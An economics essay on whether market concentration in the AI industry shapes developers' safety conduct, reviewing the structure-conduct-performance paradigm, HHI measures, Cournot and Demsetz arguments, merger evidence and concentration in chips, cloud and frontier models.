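# Market Structure and AI Safety: Does Concentration in the AI Industry Shape How Developers Behave?

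## The structure-conduct-performance paradigm and the question it poses for AI

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies markets with few firms. For about two decades in the mid-twentieth century, most American economists in the field worked within the structure-conduct-performance paradigm. They reasoned that a market's structure (how many sellers it has, how large they are, and how hard it is for others to enter) largely determines how its firms behave, and that this behaviour determines how well the market serves society. On this view, buyers in a region with one cement works will pay more for cement than buyers in a region with twenty, whoever runs the works.

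Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell in a market with few firms. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) places the AI sector much closer to concentrated oligopoly, a market with a handful of large sellers, than to perfect competition at several levels, from specialized chips to model access. A developer's safety conduct consists of its decisions about how long to test a model before release, what safeguards to build, how much to disclose, how much safety research to fund and when to start the next training run. If market structure determines safety conduct, as economists once thought it determined prices, a government that wants more careful developers should first consider how many developers the market has.

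### What Mason and Bain proposed

Until the 1930s, economists had two well-developed models of a market. In perfect competition, so many firms sell the same product that none can influence the price, while in monopoly a single firm sets it. Many real industries fit neither model. In 1933, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson each published a book on markets between these extremes. Chamberlin argued that where sellers are few, each can see that the others will match any price cut, so it gains nothing by cutting. Prices can then stay high without an agreement to fix them. *Oligopoly, Mutual Dependence and Tacit Collusion* (Chirat and Guicherd, 2021) traces how a loose group of Chamberlin's Harvard colleagues soon adopted this idea of tacit collusion and began to classify markets by the conditions that might encourage it.

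Edward Mason set out the programme in a 1939 paper on the pricing and production policies of large enterprises. In a passage that Schmalensee (2012) quotes in *On a Level with Dentists?*, he wrote that the economist's task was to explain differences in what firms do by examining "the structure of markets and the organization of firms". Mason defined structure broadly, as everything a seller takes into account in setting its policies. He wanted close studies of single industries and distrusted attempts to correlate concentration with prices across the whole economy. His students and others wrote books on aluminium, cement, cigarettes and tin cans. But the 1939 paper did not provide the classification of markets that he thought the subject needed, and by 1957 he conceded that the case studies had yielded few generalizations that could support predictions or policy.

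Joe Bain, who had studied under Mason, made the scheme usable. In 1942 he proposed classifying markets by six characteristics with two values each, which gives 64 types, and then kept only the 14 that he thought had enough real counterparts. His 1956 book *Barriers to New Competition* narrowed structure to three main variables, which were seller concentration, barriers to entry and product differentiation (how different buyers consider rival products to be). Bain assessed all three in 20 manufacturing industries. In his 1959 textbook, he wrote that his concern was "the environmental setting within which enterprises operate" (quoted in *Economics and Business*, 1990), and he explicitly left the internal running of firms to management science.

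In the finished paradigm, *structure* means the number and relative size of the sellers, the barriers to entering the market, and how far firms own their suppliers or customers. Structure depends on what *Structure–Conduct–Performance* (Perloff, Karp and Golan, 2010) calls basic conditions, such as technology and demand. For example, if one efficient plant can supply half a country, the country will have few such plants. *Conduct* is what firms choose to do, including how they price and invest, whether they collude or try to drive rivals out, and how thoroughly they test a product before selling it. *Performance* is how well the results serve society, which economists of the time measured by prices, profits and efficiency. Bain deliberately defined performance narrowly. According to *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm* (Panhans, 2023), he thought that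 whether big business undermines democracy was an important question, but he declined to take it up.

Conduct was difficult to study from the start because it is hard to see in statistics, and Bain admitted that empirical work of his kind left it "substantially unascertained". In practice, researchers compared structure directly with performance, as Bain did in a 1951 study of concentration and profits, and inferred the conduct that connected them. Bain based his conclusions about conduct on case studies of light bulbs, oil, cigarettes and steel. Very high concentration seemed to go with firms that took account of one another without colluding. Panhans reports that entry barriers did not seem to have much systematic effect on conduct. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the paradigm to AI safety, where conduct is the thing to be explained.

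### Market power and how to measure concentration

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that tries this loses its customers. Even in a market with few sellers, high profits ought to attract new firms that bring the price back down. A barrier to entry is anything that lets established firms earn high profits without attracting new ones. Bain's definition, which the chapter *Barriers to Entry* quotes in full, concerns how far established sellers can persistently keep their prices above the competitive level before new firms find it worthwhile to enter. He traced such barriers to economies of scale (unit costs that fall as output grows), product differentiation (buyers' attachment to existing products), and absolute cost advantages, such as control of a patent. He judged product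 differentiation the most important barrier in his 20 industries.

Economists commonly measure concentration in one of two ways. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest firms, usually the top four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms, and it runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take a market in which four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The four-firm ratio is 100 percent. The HHI is

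40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the same four firms had 25 percent each, the ratio would still be 100 percent, but the HHI would drop to 2,500. Squaring the shares gives big firms extra weight. *Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of earlier US merger guidelines, justifies this by big firms' greater importance in competition.

A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent combined, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines US agencies adopted in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger there harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The firms can try to rebut this presumption.

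Both measures describe only part of what Bain meant by structure, which also included how easily new firms can enter. An HHI of 3,000 is possible both in a market that any well-funded start-up could enter within a year and in one that nobody could enter.

### The appeal to regulators

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, targets conduct. To act against a dominant firm, the government had to prove that the firm had excluded its rivals, and such cases were slow and expensive. The Department of Justice sued IBM in 1969 over its tactics in the computer market and dropped the suit thirteen years later. Market shares are much easier to establish than tactics. If structure reliably produces conduct, an official can infer a firm's conduct from the number of sellers and the barriers to entry, without having to prove it directly, which is the hardest part of the case.

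Bain wanted the law to make monopolistic market structures generally illegal, "without particular reference to market conduct". In 1959, Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner made a related proposal for an agency with the power to break up firms that held unreasonable market power, but it was never adopted. The structural approach had more success with mergers. In 1963 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a Philadelphia bank, that a merger which gives one firm an undue share of a market and significantly raises concentration is unlawful unless evidence shows otherwise. Turner ran the government's Antitrust Division from 1965 to 1968 and issued its first merger guidelines.

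The Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines* state the paradigm plainly when they say that the conduct of firms in a market "tends to be controlled by the structure of that market". Where the top four firms held roughly 75 percent or more of a market, the Department would ordinarily challenge a firm with a 10 percent share for buying one with 2 percent. The guidelines also defend this approach on the grounds that a short list of structural factors makes decisions easier for officials and more predictable for companies.

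Economists had largely moved on from the paradigm by the 1980s, in part because critics argued that efficient firms grow both large and profitable, which would mean that performance shapes structure. The legal presumption remained, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that the 2023 guidelines still shape American merger review.

### Structural risk

Sixty years after Bain's textbook, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made a similar argument from political science in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that people who worried about AI mostly sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system for harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking further back, at what later became known as structural risk, which arises because a technology changes the incentives of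 many actors, without any of them being careless or malicious.

Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. The railways worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. To tell structural risk from other kinds, one can ask whether different behaviour by one person, such as a more patient engineer, would have prevented the harm. If so, the cause lies with that person rather than the situation. If the danger would have remained about the same, the risk is structural and, as with an avalanche, it is more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

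Bain's explanation of a high price has the same form. If a firm in a concentrated industry replaced its manager, the price would probably stay the same, because the new manager would face the same rivals and barriers. Both accounts explain behaviour by the actor's situation rather than the actor's character. A current example comes from the AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies an obstacle that their agreement does not remove: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

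In the 2019 essay, though, "structure" means something broader than market structure, as the essay's best example shows. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Some of that pressure came from the market and some from inside the company, and no concentration index would have measured the internal pressure. Market structure is therefore at most one part of the situation a developer faces.

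### From prices to safety

Mason and Bain built their framework to explain prices and profits, and some of their reasoning does not carry over when the framework is extended to testing and release dates. A monopolist's customers bear its high prices and notice them, but an unsafe AI system may harm people who never bought anything. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes many potential harms from AI as externalities and compares them to pollution. Competition can push prices down, but it does not by itself make a seller pay for damage to bystanders.

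The paradigm's founders also had doubts about applying it to young industries. Mason wrote in 1957 that where innovation is rapid, market share is "essentially irrelevant to a judgement of market power". In 1968, the Department of Justice made an exception for cases in which basic technological change was creating new industries and making the meaning of market structure uncertain. Frontier AI fits that description closely.

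If applied to AI anyway, the paradigm yields two opposing predictions. With few firms, each may feel less pressure to rush. The *International AI Safety Report* cites economic theory that highly competitive markets with a large first-mover advantage tend to reward risk-taking, until risk-takers are common among the surviving firms. With most rivals gone, much of that reward should disappear. But firms with few rivals may also grow careless, because their customers have few alternatives. The 1968 guidelines warned that concentration encourages "inefficient methods of production", and skimping on testing seems similar.

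A hypothetical example shows how the same change in market structure can produce either result. A developer is deciding whether to hold a model back for another month of testing. The delay would cost it $50 million in business lost to rivals and prevent $200 million of expected harm. The developer would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and departing customers. The other $180 million is an externality, which the developer does not count. Because $20 million is less than $50 million, it releases the model. If most of its rivals were gone, customers would have fewer alternatives during the delay, so waiting would cost only $5 million and the developer would wait. But customers would also have fewer alternatives after an accident. If that cut the developer's share of the harm from $20 million to $2 million, it would release the model without the extra testing.

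Concentration can reduce both what a developer loses by being cautious and what it gains. Counting firms does not show which falls further, because that depends on facts about AI customers, liability and the value of being first. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that, as of January 2025, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

Another possible answer is that market structure matters much less than either prediction assumes. Porter, in *The Structure Within Industries and Companies' Performance*, observed that industrial organization theory had mostly treated the firms in an industry as alike in every economically important respect except size. Researchers in business strategy tend to doubt this and look for the causes of conduct inside the firm, in its leaders' goals and its staff's skills. Mason partly anticipated this view in 1939, when he insisted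 that firms are not "undifferentiated profit maximizing agencies" whose organization has no effect on how they respond to a market.

Technology may matter more than either. A cheap and reliable way to test models would probably lead developers to test more, regardless of how concentrated the industry was. The cost of training a frontier model also limits how many developers there can be, so technology could produce a correlation between concentration and careful conduct even if neither causes the other. Comparing developers within the industry is more informative. If structure governs conduct, developers that sell to the same customers against the same rivals should treat safety in much the same way. Any differences between them must have another explanation.

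## Does concentration cause market power? Tests and critics of the paradigm

Bain and the economists who followed him tested the paradigm mainly on profits, because company accounts report profits but not conduct. If having few sellers weakens competition, firms in concentrated industries should earn higher profits than others. In most early studies, they did. Economists then argued for decades about why, and the mistakes they found in one another's work are easy to repeat when comparing AI developers.

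### Bain's 42 industries and the studies that followed

Bain (1951), in *Relation of Profit Rate to Industry Concentration*, started with 149 Census-defined American manufacturing industries. He dropped those whose Census definitions did not resemble real markets, which left 83, and his main sample had 42. For each industry, he took the combined share of the eight largest firms and the leading firms' average after-tax profit as a percentage of owners' equity, for 1936 to 1940. When he sorted the industries by concentration, he saw a break in profit rates at 70 percent.

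The leading firms earned an average of 6.9 percent a year in the 20 industries below that line and about 12 percent in the 22 above it. Schmalensee's *Inter-industry Studies of Structure and Performance* (1989), a chapter in the *Handbook of Industrial Organization*, gives the first figure and the arithmetic behind the second. Within each group, more concentrated industries were not noticeably more profitable. Bain tentatively concluded that above some threshold of concentration, firms manage to price somewhat as a monopolist would.

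The gap was statistically significant but not very large in money. In his 1989 review, Schmalensee puts prices in the concentrated industries at about 4.6 percent above cost, where cost includes a normal return for the owners. Only three of the 22 earned more than 16 percent. The most profitable was aircraft, where conditions were far from settled in the 1930s. In *Concentration and Profit Rates*, Gort and Singamsetti (1976) question the choice of period, because the business cycle moved profits so much in those years that Bain may largely have measured which industries were most sensitive to it.

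Other economists repeated Bain's analysis with more industries and with regressions, which estimate how profit varies with concentration while holding other measured factors constant. Schmalensee remarked in 2012 that few of them prepared their data as carefully as Bain had. In 1974 Leonard Weiss, one of the paradigm's best defenders, found a positive relation between concentration and profit in 42 of the 46 studies he reviewed. He took this as strong evidence that concentration helps firms collude, though he noted that the relation was generally weak.

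In 1968, before Weiss had counted these findings, a White House task force wanted to act on them. It proposed breaking up concentrated industries until the top four firms held less than 50 percent of the market and no firm held more than 12 percent. One member, the lawyer Robert Bork, dissented. According to *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy* (Pautler, 1982), Bork thought the underlying studies were shaky and added that a correlation between concentration and profit, "if it were shown to exist, would prove nothing".

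### The formula that links margins to the HHI

Bain's theory was mostly verbal. A formal link between concentration and market power comes from a much older model, which the French mathematician Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In this model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers buy everything the firms produce.

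Write P for the price, Q for total output, qᵢ for firm i's output and cᵢ for its marginal cost, which is constant here. The firm's profit is (P − cᵢ)qᵢ. If it makes one more unit, it earns the price of that unit but also pushes the price down slightly on everything else it sells. At the most profitable output these effects and the cost of the unit balance:

P + qᵢ(dP/dQ) = cᵢ.

Now move cᵢ to the left and the price effect to the right, and divide by P. The firm's market share is sᵢ = qᵢ/Q. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. In these terms the condition becomes

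(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε.

The left side is the firm's price-cost margin, the part of the price that exceeds marginal cost. To get the average margin for the whole market, weight each firm's margin by its share and add them up:

Σ sᵢ(P − cᵢ)/P = Σ sᵢ²/ε = HHI/ε,

with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. In a market with an HHI of 3,000, or 0.30, and an elasticity of 1.5, the average margin is 0.30/1.5, or 20 percent of the price.

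In this derivation, costs and demand determine how much each firm produces, and those outputs determine the price, the market shares and the HHI together. The derivation therefore does not prove the paradigm's claim that concentration causes market power.

The result also assumes that each firm expects no response from its rivals when it changes its output. Lee (2007), in *SCP, NEIO and Beyond*, derives a more general version in which the average margin is (1 + λ)HHI/ε, where λ is the extra output a firm expects from its rivals when it adds one unit of its own. In Cournot's model, λ is 0. If two equal firms each expect the other to match any increase, λ is 1 and they charge the monopoly price. If λ is −1, price equals marginal cost however high the HHI is. In these terms, Bain's hypothesis is that λ rises with concentration. A regression of profits on the HHI does not test this, because the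 formula gives a positive relation even when λ is constant.

### Demsetz: efficient firms grow and profit

Harold Demsetz made the best-known version of this objection in 1973. He argued that when nothing blocks entry, a few firms can come to supply most of a market only by being better at making or selling the product. Their low costs let them grow and also make them profitable, so concentration and profit rise together even if nobody colludes.

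Cournot's model shows how this can happen. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q and two firms each have a unit cost of 40. In equilibrium, each firm produces (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3, where c₁ is its own unit cost and c₂ is its rival's, so each makes 20 units. The price is 60 and the HHI is 5,000. Each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400, so total profit is 800.

Firm 1 then cuts its cost to 10. It now produces 40 units, firm 2 produces 10, and the price falls to 50. With shares of 80 and 20 percent, the HHI rises to 6,400 + 400 = 6,800. Firm 1 earns 40 × 40 = 1,600 and firm 2 earns 10 × 10 = 100, so total profit more than doubles, to 1,700. The average margin rises from 33 to 68 percent, which matches the formula. A researcher who saw only the HHI and the profits would find the pattern Bain found, and might suggest splitting up firm 1, even though its customers now pay less than before.

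Demsetz tested a prediction on which the two explanations differ. If firms in a concentrated industry collude to raise the price, small firms sell at that price too and should share in the gains. Using data for 1963, he sorted firms in 95 industries by size. Large firms earned more in concentrated industries than in unconcentrated ones, but small firms did not. Bain had seen something similar in 1951, when he wrote that smaller firms "tended to fare about the same regardless of industry concentration". In 1978, Carter compared the four largest firms with the next four in each of more than 600 narrowly defined industries. The margins of the top four rose with concentration, while the relation for the next four was much weaker and not statistically significant.

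This counts against the simplest story about collusion, but it does not establish Demsetz's account. Small firms may have high costs, and a leader that keeps prices high can keep them in business when they would otherwise have closed. Their profits would look ordinary because their high costs offset the higher prices. Demsetz's account also implies that firms with larger market shares should be more profitable than others in the same industry. Schmalensee's 1989 review reports that this pattern is generally not strong within particular manufacturing industries, and that a few unusual industries may explain the strong relation in data pooled across industries.

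Changes over time also do not fully fit the view that large firms' efficiency explains the link between concentration and profit. Schmalensee (1987), in *Intra-Industry Profitability Differences in U.S. Manufacturing*, tracked large firms' profit advantage from 1953 to 1983 with twelve measures. The advantage shrank on all twelve and was greatest in recessions, whereas other researchers had found that the link between concentration and profit was strongest in booms. If efficiency were the whole explanation, the advantage and the link should have risen and fallen together.

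Both effects can operate in the same industry. In 1977, Sam Peltzman tried to separate them using two decades of data on 165 industries. He found that unit costs fell most where concentration was rising. Firms kept part of the savings as profit but passed on enough to lower prices. Frederic Scherer replied that in many of these industries the gains came from new products, which led to rapid growth and then to economies of scale. By his explanation, rising concentration did not cause the lower costs in those industries.

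### Accounting profits

The economists on both sides of this argument mostly relied on company accounts, which do not measure profit the way economic theory defines it. Suppose a firm has a factory worth 100 and know-how worth another 100, built up through research. After replacing worn-out assets, it earns 20 a year. Its true return is 20 on 200, or 10 percent. But accountants usually treat research spending as a running cost, so the know-how is left out of the firm's assets and the books show a return of 20 percent. Judged by these accounts, an industry that depends on research will look more monopolistic than it is.

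Errors of this kind are most misleading when they vary with concentration. The economist George Stigler found one such error in the reported profits of small American corporations. Their owners had a tax reason to pay themselves large salaries instead of dividends, which lowered reported profits, and small corporations held a larger share of assets in unconcentrated industries. The practice would therefore make profits appear to rise with concentration even if they did not. It would also make small firms look less profitable in comparisons like Demsetz's.

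Franklin Fisher, who testified for IBM in the government's case against it, concluded that looking for monopoly profits in accounting returns was "a totally misleading enterprise" (quoted in Panhans). Schmalensee takes a milder view in his 1989 review, finding little sign that firms in concentrated industries choose different accounting methods from other firms. Using stock-market values instead of accounting returns did not resolve the paradigm's problems. Lindenberg and Ross compared the market value of 246 large firms with the cost of replacing their assets, and found a positive but statistically insignificant relation to concentration.

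High profits may also be temporary. Yale Brozen, a Chicago economist, argued in the early 1970s that Bain had measured industries when they were out of equilibrium, and that their high returns tended to fade. Pautler contrasts this with Dennis Mueller's study of 472 firms between 1949 and 1973. Mueller divided the firms into eight equal groups by initial profit rate. If early profits had no bearing on later ones, a firm from the top group would have had a 12.5 percent chance of being there in later years. The actual figure was about 34 percent. Profits did erode, but more slowly than they should in a very competitive economy.

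### Contestable markets

Concentration measures count only the firms already in a market. Economists of the Chicago school, who generally trusted competition more than regulation, thought these measures overlooked firms that could enter. Richard Posner argued that the cost of building an efficient plant, which Bain's followers would call a barrier to entry, falls on established firms too, because they must eventually replace their own plants. In his example, a plant that costs $10 million and lasts ten years costs any firm, new or established, about $1 million a year.

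William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig turned the general idea into a theory in their 1982 book *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*. A market is contestable if entry and exit are so easy that even a single seller must behave competitively. An entrant must have access to the same technology and customers as the established firm, and must be able to recover its investment when it leaves and to start selling before the established firm changes its price. If the sole seller in such a market charges more than its average cost, a newcomer can undercut it, collect the profit and leave before the seller responds. The seller would therefore earn no monopoly profit, even though the HHI would be 10,000.

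Airlines were the favourite example because a plane can move from one route to another overnight. After Congress deregulated American air fares in 1978, economists could check the theory against prices. They found that fares still depended on how many airlines actually flew a route, and that potential competitors only partly held fares down. An established airline can cut its fares in hours, well before a newcomer has sold many tickets.

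The theory also requires that entrants be able to get their money back. Posner's example leaves out the difference between a firm that has already built its plant and one that must decide whether to risk $10 million on a plant it may not be able to resell. A frontier AI developer faces a severe version of this problem. It cannot recover the cost of a training run if the finished model attracts no customers, and rivals can always raise the spending needed to compete by training larger models, which makes the outlay what the economist John Sutton called an endogenous sunk cost.

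Contestability still matters for the argument about safety because a count of current developers does not measure the pressure from potential entrants. Where entry is easy, the only remaining seller would face nearly as much pressure as one with ten rivals. If it delayed a release for another month of testing, a new entrant could take its customers.

### Game theory

In the 1970s economists began to rebuild the subject using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They found that the same market structure can lead to very different conduct.

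In the earlier example of two firms with a unit cost of 40, the price depends on how they compete. If they choose quantities, as Cournot assumed, the price is 60. If they sell identical products and compete by setting prices, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches 40 and profit is zero. If they compete month after month and each expects a price cut to start a long price war, they may settle on the monopoly price of 70 without discussing it. The HHI is 5,000 in all three cases, so predicting the price requires knowing how quickly each firm can see and respond to the other's moves, whether it has spare capacity, and how much it cares about future profits.

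Game theory undermined the Chicago critics as well. They had argued that selling at a loss to drive out a rival was usually irrational, because the firm would never recover the losses. That conclusion assumed that everyone knew everyone else's costs and intentions. When theorists dropped the assumption, they found that a firm could rationally fight one entrant at a loss to convince later ones that it would always fight. Panhans describes how models with imperfect information revived concern about many of the practices that had worried Mason and Bain.

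They also strengthened the case against treating structure as given. A firm that scares off entrants is choosing how concentrated its market will be.

### Why regressions on concentration do not identify causes

When Schmalensee reviewed the field in 1989, economists had run hundreds of regressions across industries, and the pattern that Weiss had found in 1974 had not held up well. Schmalensee concluded that any relation between concentration and profit was statistically weak and usually small, that it varied across countries and periods, and that it disappeared in many studies with several explanatory variables. In American data, the relation had more or less vanished during the 1970s. When researchers included each firm's own market share in the regression, the effect of industry concentration was generally insignificant or negative.

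Schmalensee also thought that no refinement of the method would fix the problem. To separate cause from effect, a researcher needs something that changes concentration but affects profits in no other way, and he doubted that researchers could often find it. Mergers and investment change concentration, advertising changes how buyers see rival products, and firms lobby for rules that suit them. Even imports, which one well-known study treated as an outside influence, respond to high domestic prices. He thought comparisons across industries were still useful for describing patterns, as long as nobody mistook the patterns for causes.

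Timothy Bresnahan's chapter in the same handbook described an alternative, in which the researcher studies one industry closely and infers firms' conduct from how its prices move. Suppose buyers become less sensitive to price but would still buy the same amount at today's price. Firms with market power will raise the price, while competitive firms will not, because their costs haven't changed. With good data on demand and costs, an economist can use such shifts to estimate how competitively firms behave, without assuming that concentration determines it.

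Bresnahan's own 1987 study of American cars compared prices and sales across models in 1954, 1955 and 1956. The data fitted collusion in 1954 and 1956 but competition in 1955, when output jumped and prices fell. Concentration may have made collusion possible, but since essentially the same few manufacturers sold cars in all three years, it cannot explain why they stopped colluding in 1955.

The results of single-industry studies depend on the model of demand and cost that the researcher chooses, and a finding about cars may not hold for cement. Salinger (1990) suggests combining these studies with comparisons across industries. The comparisons supply an initial expectation, which a study of the particular industry then revises, much as an experiment would.

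Regressions on concentration came back in the 2010s, when economists noticed signs of rising concentration and markups across the American economy. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton responded in 2019 that the profession had discredited this approach long ago. They mainly argued that concentration is itself a result of what firms and customers do, so its effect on price depends on what made it change, and there is no single effect to estimate.

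Each row below changes one thing about the two-firm example and leaves demand the same. The firms behave as Cournot assumed, except in the two rows where they collude or fight a price war.

| Situation | Price | HHI | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, each with unit cost 40 | 60 | 5,000 | 800 |
| One firm cuts its cost to 10 | 50 | 6,800 | 1,700 |
| The two firms merge | 70 | 10,000 | 900 |
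| A third firm with cost 40 enters | 55 | 3,333 | 675 |
| The two firms collude | 70 | 5,000 | 900 |
| The two firms fight a price war | 40 | 5,000 | 0 |

The cost cut and the merger both raise the HHI, but the cost cut lowers the price by 10 and the merger raises it by 10. A regression that pooled many such markets would yield some average of the two effects, which would not predict the price change in either case. Profit doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it rises in both.

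Berry and his colleagues still saw a use for measuring concentration. They suggested that economists establish whether concentration, markups and prices were rising, and how they moved together, before saying anything about causes. Panhans points out that much of the older research had done roughly that.

### What the defenders can still claim

The table also suggests that prices are a better test than profits, because Demsetz's efficient firm and Bain's colluding firms both earn high profits, but only the colluding firms charge higher prices. Weiss turned to prices in his later work. Comparing local markets for the same product, such as groceries in different towns, avoids most of the accounting problems and holds the technology roughly constant. He concluded that concentration "really makes a difference in prices as well as in profits", and in 1990 he said he expected this to be his most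 lasting contribution.

Price comparisons weaken Demsetz's objection but do not prove that concentration raises prices. A small, remote town may have both one grocer and high delivery costs, so its prices would be high even if a second grocer opened.

Mergers come closer to an experiment, because the number of firms changes on a known date. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken studied five mergers in consumer products that American agencies had allowed but might well have challenged, and found that four led to some price increases. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg examined the 2008 joint venture that combined the American operations of the brewers Miller and Coors. Beer prices rose abruptly soon after, at the new company and its main rival, Anheuser-Busch. Anheuser-Busch raised its prices by more than Miller and Weinberg could explain if each firm was still setting prices independently.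 Because Anheuser-Busch was not part of the joint venture, its price increase is some of the best evidence that a change in structure can change conduct. But researchers tend to choose mergers that looked doubtful in advance, so these results do not describe the average merger.

In 1974, Hay and Kelley studied American industries in which the government had brought price-fixing cases. They found that explicit collusion was most common in concentrated industries, especially those with uniform products. This supports Bain, but Schmalensee notes in his 1989 review that these firms would not have needed to break the law if concentration made it easy to keep prices high without talking.

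The legal presumption against mergers that greatly increase concentration has a sounder basis than the old regressions. In a merger, the HHI rises because one competitor has absorbed another, so the reviewing agency knows why concentration rose. Cost savings could still protect buyers, but they would have to be large. If the two firms in the example merged, their unit cost would have to fall from 40 to 20 to keep the price at 60.

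The weight officials give the presumption has varied. An essay from the Cato Institute, written before the latest guidelines, credits Demsetz's argument with helping to change how economists viewed concentrated markets. It adds that many mergers the government would have challenged under its 1968 rules no longer attracted any attention. The 2023 Merger Guidelines partly restored the stricter approach. Besides the HHI test, they also presume harm when a merged firm would have more than 30 percent of a market and the merger adds more than 100 points to the HHI. After the change of administration in 2025, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in February that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

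### Tests for a claim about safety

Suppose a researcher reports that AI developers test their models for longer in the parts of the industry with fewer competitors. The history of the paradigm suggests several things to check before concluding that competition makes developers careless.

The relationship between concentration and testing may depend on what reduced the number of competitors. A merger, a bankruptcy, a shortage of chips and one developer's technical breakthrough would all raise the HHI, but each could affect testing differently. A new law, for example, might require expensive tests that small developers cannot afford. They would leave the market and the remaining developers would test for longer. Concentration and caution would both rise, but the law would have caused both.

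Demsetz's argument applies to AI safety with little change. Customers such as banks and hospitals may prefer a developer that tests thoroughly, so careful developers grow and come to dominate the market. In a market that rewards speed, careless developers would grow instead. The order of events can help show whether size made a developer careful. If the leading developer already tested for longer than its rivals when it was small, its later size cannot be the original reason for the longer testing.

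Demsetz's comparison by firm size is also useful for studying AI developers. If concentration relieves the pressure to rush, it should do so for every developer in the market, including the small ones. If only the leader tests for longer, the reason could simply be that it has more money and staff. But small developers might have to hurry to survive against a much larger rival, just as the small firms in his data may have had high costs, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

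Measures of safety conduct deserve as much suspicion as accounting profit did, because developers decide what to publish about their own testing. A developer that reports 400 hours of tests may have done less than one that reports nothing, and a large company with lawyers and a press office may document more without testing more. If disclosure rises with company size, it will produce a false link between concentration and caution, much as owners' salaries produced one between concentration and profits.

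Conduct can also change when market structure does not. In 1955, car makers started a price war even though the same companies were selling cars as before. If the same few AI developers test their models for months one year and for days the next, something other than the number of developers must have caused the change.

Finally, frontier AI offers very few cases. Bain's 42 industries and Weiss's 46 studies were not enough to settle what causes high profits, so a regression across a handful of frontier developers has little chance of doing better. A more promising approach, similar to the beer study, would be to find one event that added or removed a competitor for reasons unrelated to safety, then compare how testing changed at that firm's rivals and at developers that did not compete with it.

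## How concentrated chips, cloud computing and frontier models are, and why

A frontier developer buys from two other industries. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell the processors that train and run AI models, and cloud companies such as Amazon rent out data centres full of these processors. Economists call these suppliers upstream of the developer because they are nearer to the raw inputs, and they call the people and businesses that use the developer's models downstream. Concentration differs greatly between these layers, and the level measured within each layer depends on what the researcher counts.

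### Three layers, several ways to count

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite a Wells Fargo estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors on which most developers rely. They do not say whether this is a share of chips or of dollars. The estimate also excludes rival AI chips such as Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs. That omission matters more now that Google sells whole TPU systems to customers. Google's cloud chief credited these systems with a meaningful part of the division's growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. If data centres held 50 other AI chips for every 100 GPUs, Nvidia's 98 GPUs would be about 65 percent of all AI chips. Competition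 from Google in chip design does not add a second manufacturer, however, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google.

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Synergy. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, followed by Oracle and Alibaba with 4 percent each. The top three together held almost the same share as a year earlier, but Amazon had lost three percentage points and Google had gained three. Two frontier developers, Anthropic and SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year), entered the top ten cloud sellers for the first time.

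AI services accounted for only about a third of that spending, according to Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), a Slovenian report on the same data, so the ranking for AI work alone could look different. Shares of spending also exclude the computing capacity that companies keep for their own use. Meta, for example, is not on Synergy's list of cloud sellers, but it is one of four companies, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to West's (2026) testimony to the Senate banking committee.

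How concentrated the market for models is depends even more on the definition. Korinek and Vipra use estimates that 39 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023 went to OpenAI's ChatGPT, 30 percent to Microsoft's products and 7 percent to Google's. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's technology accounted for 69 percent. Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, had no share by this measure because they earned no revenue.

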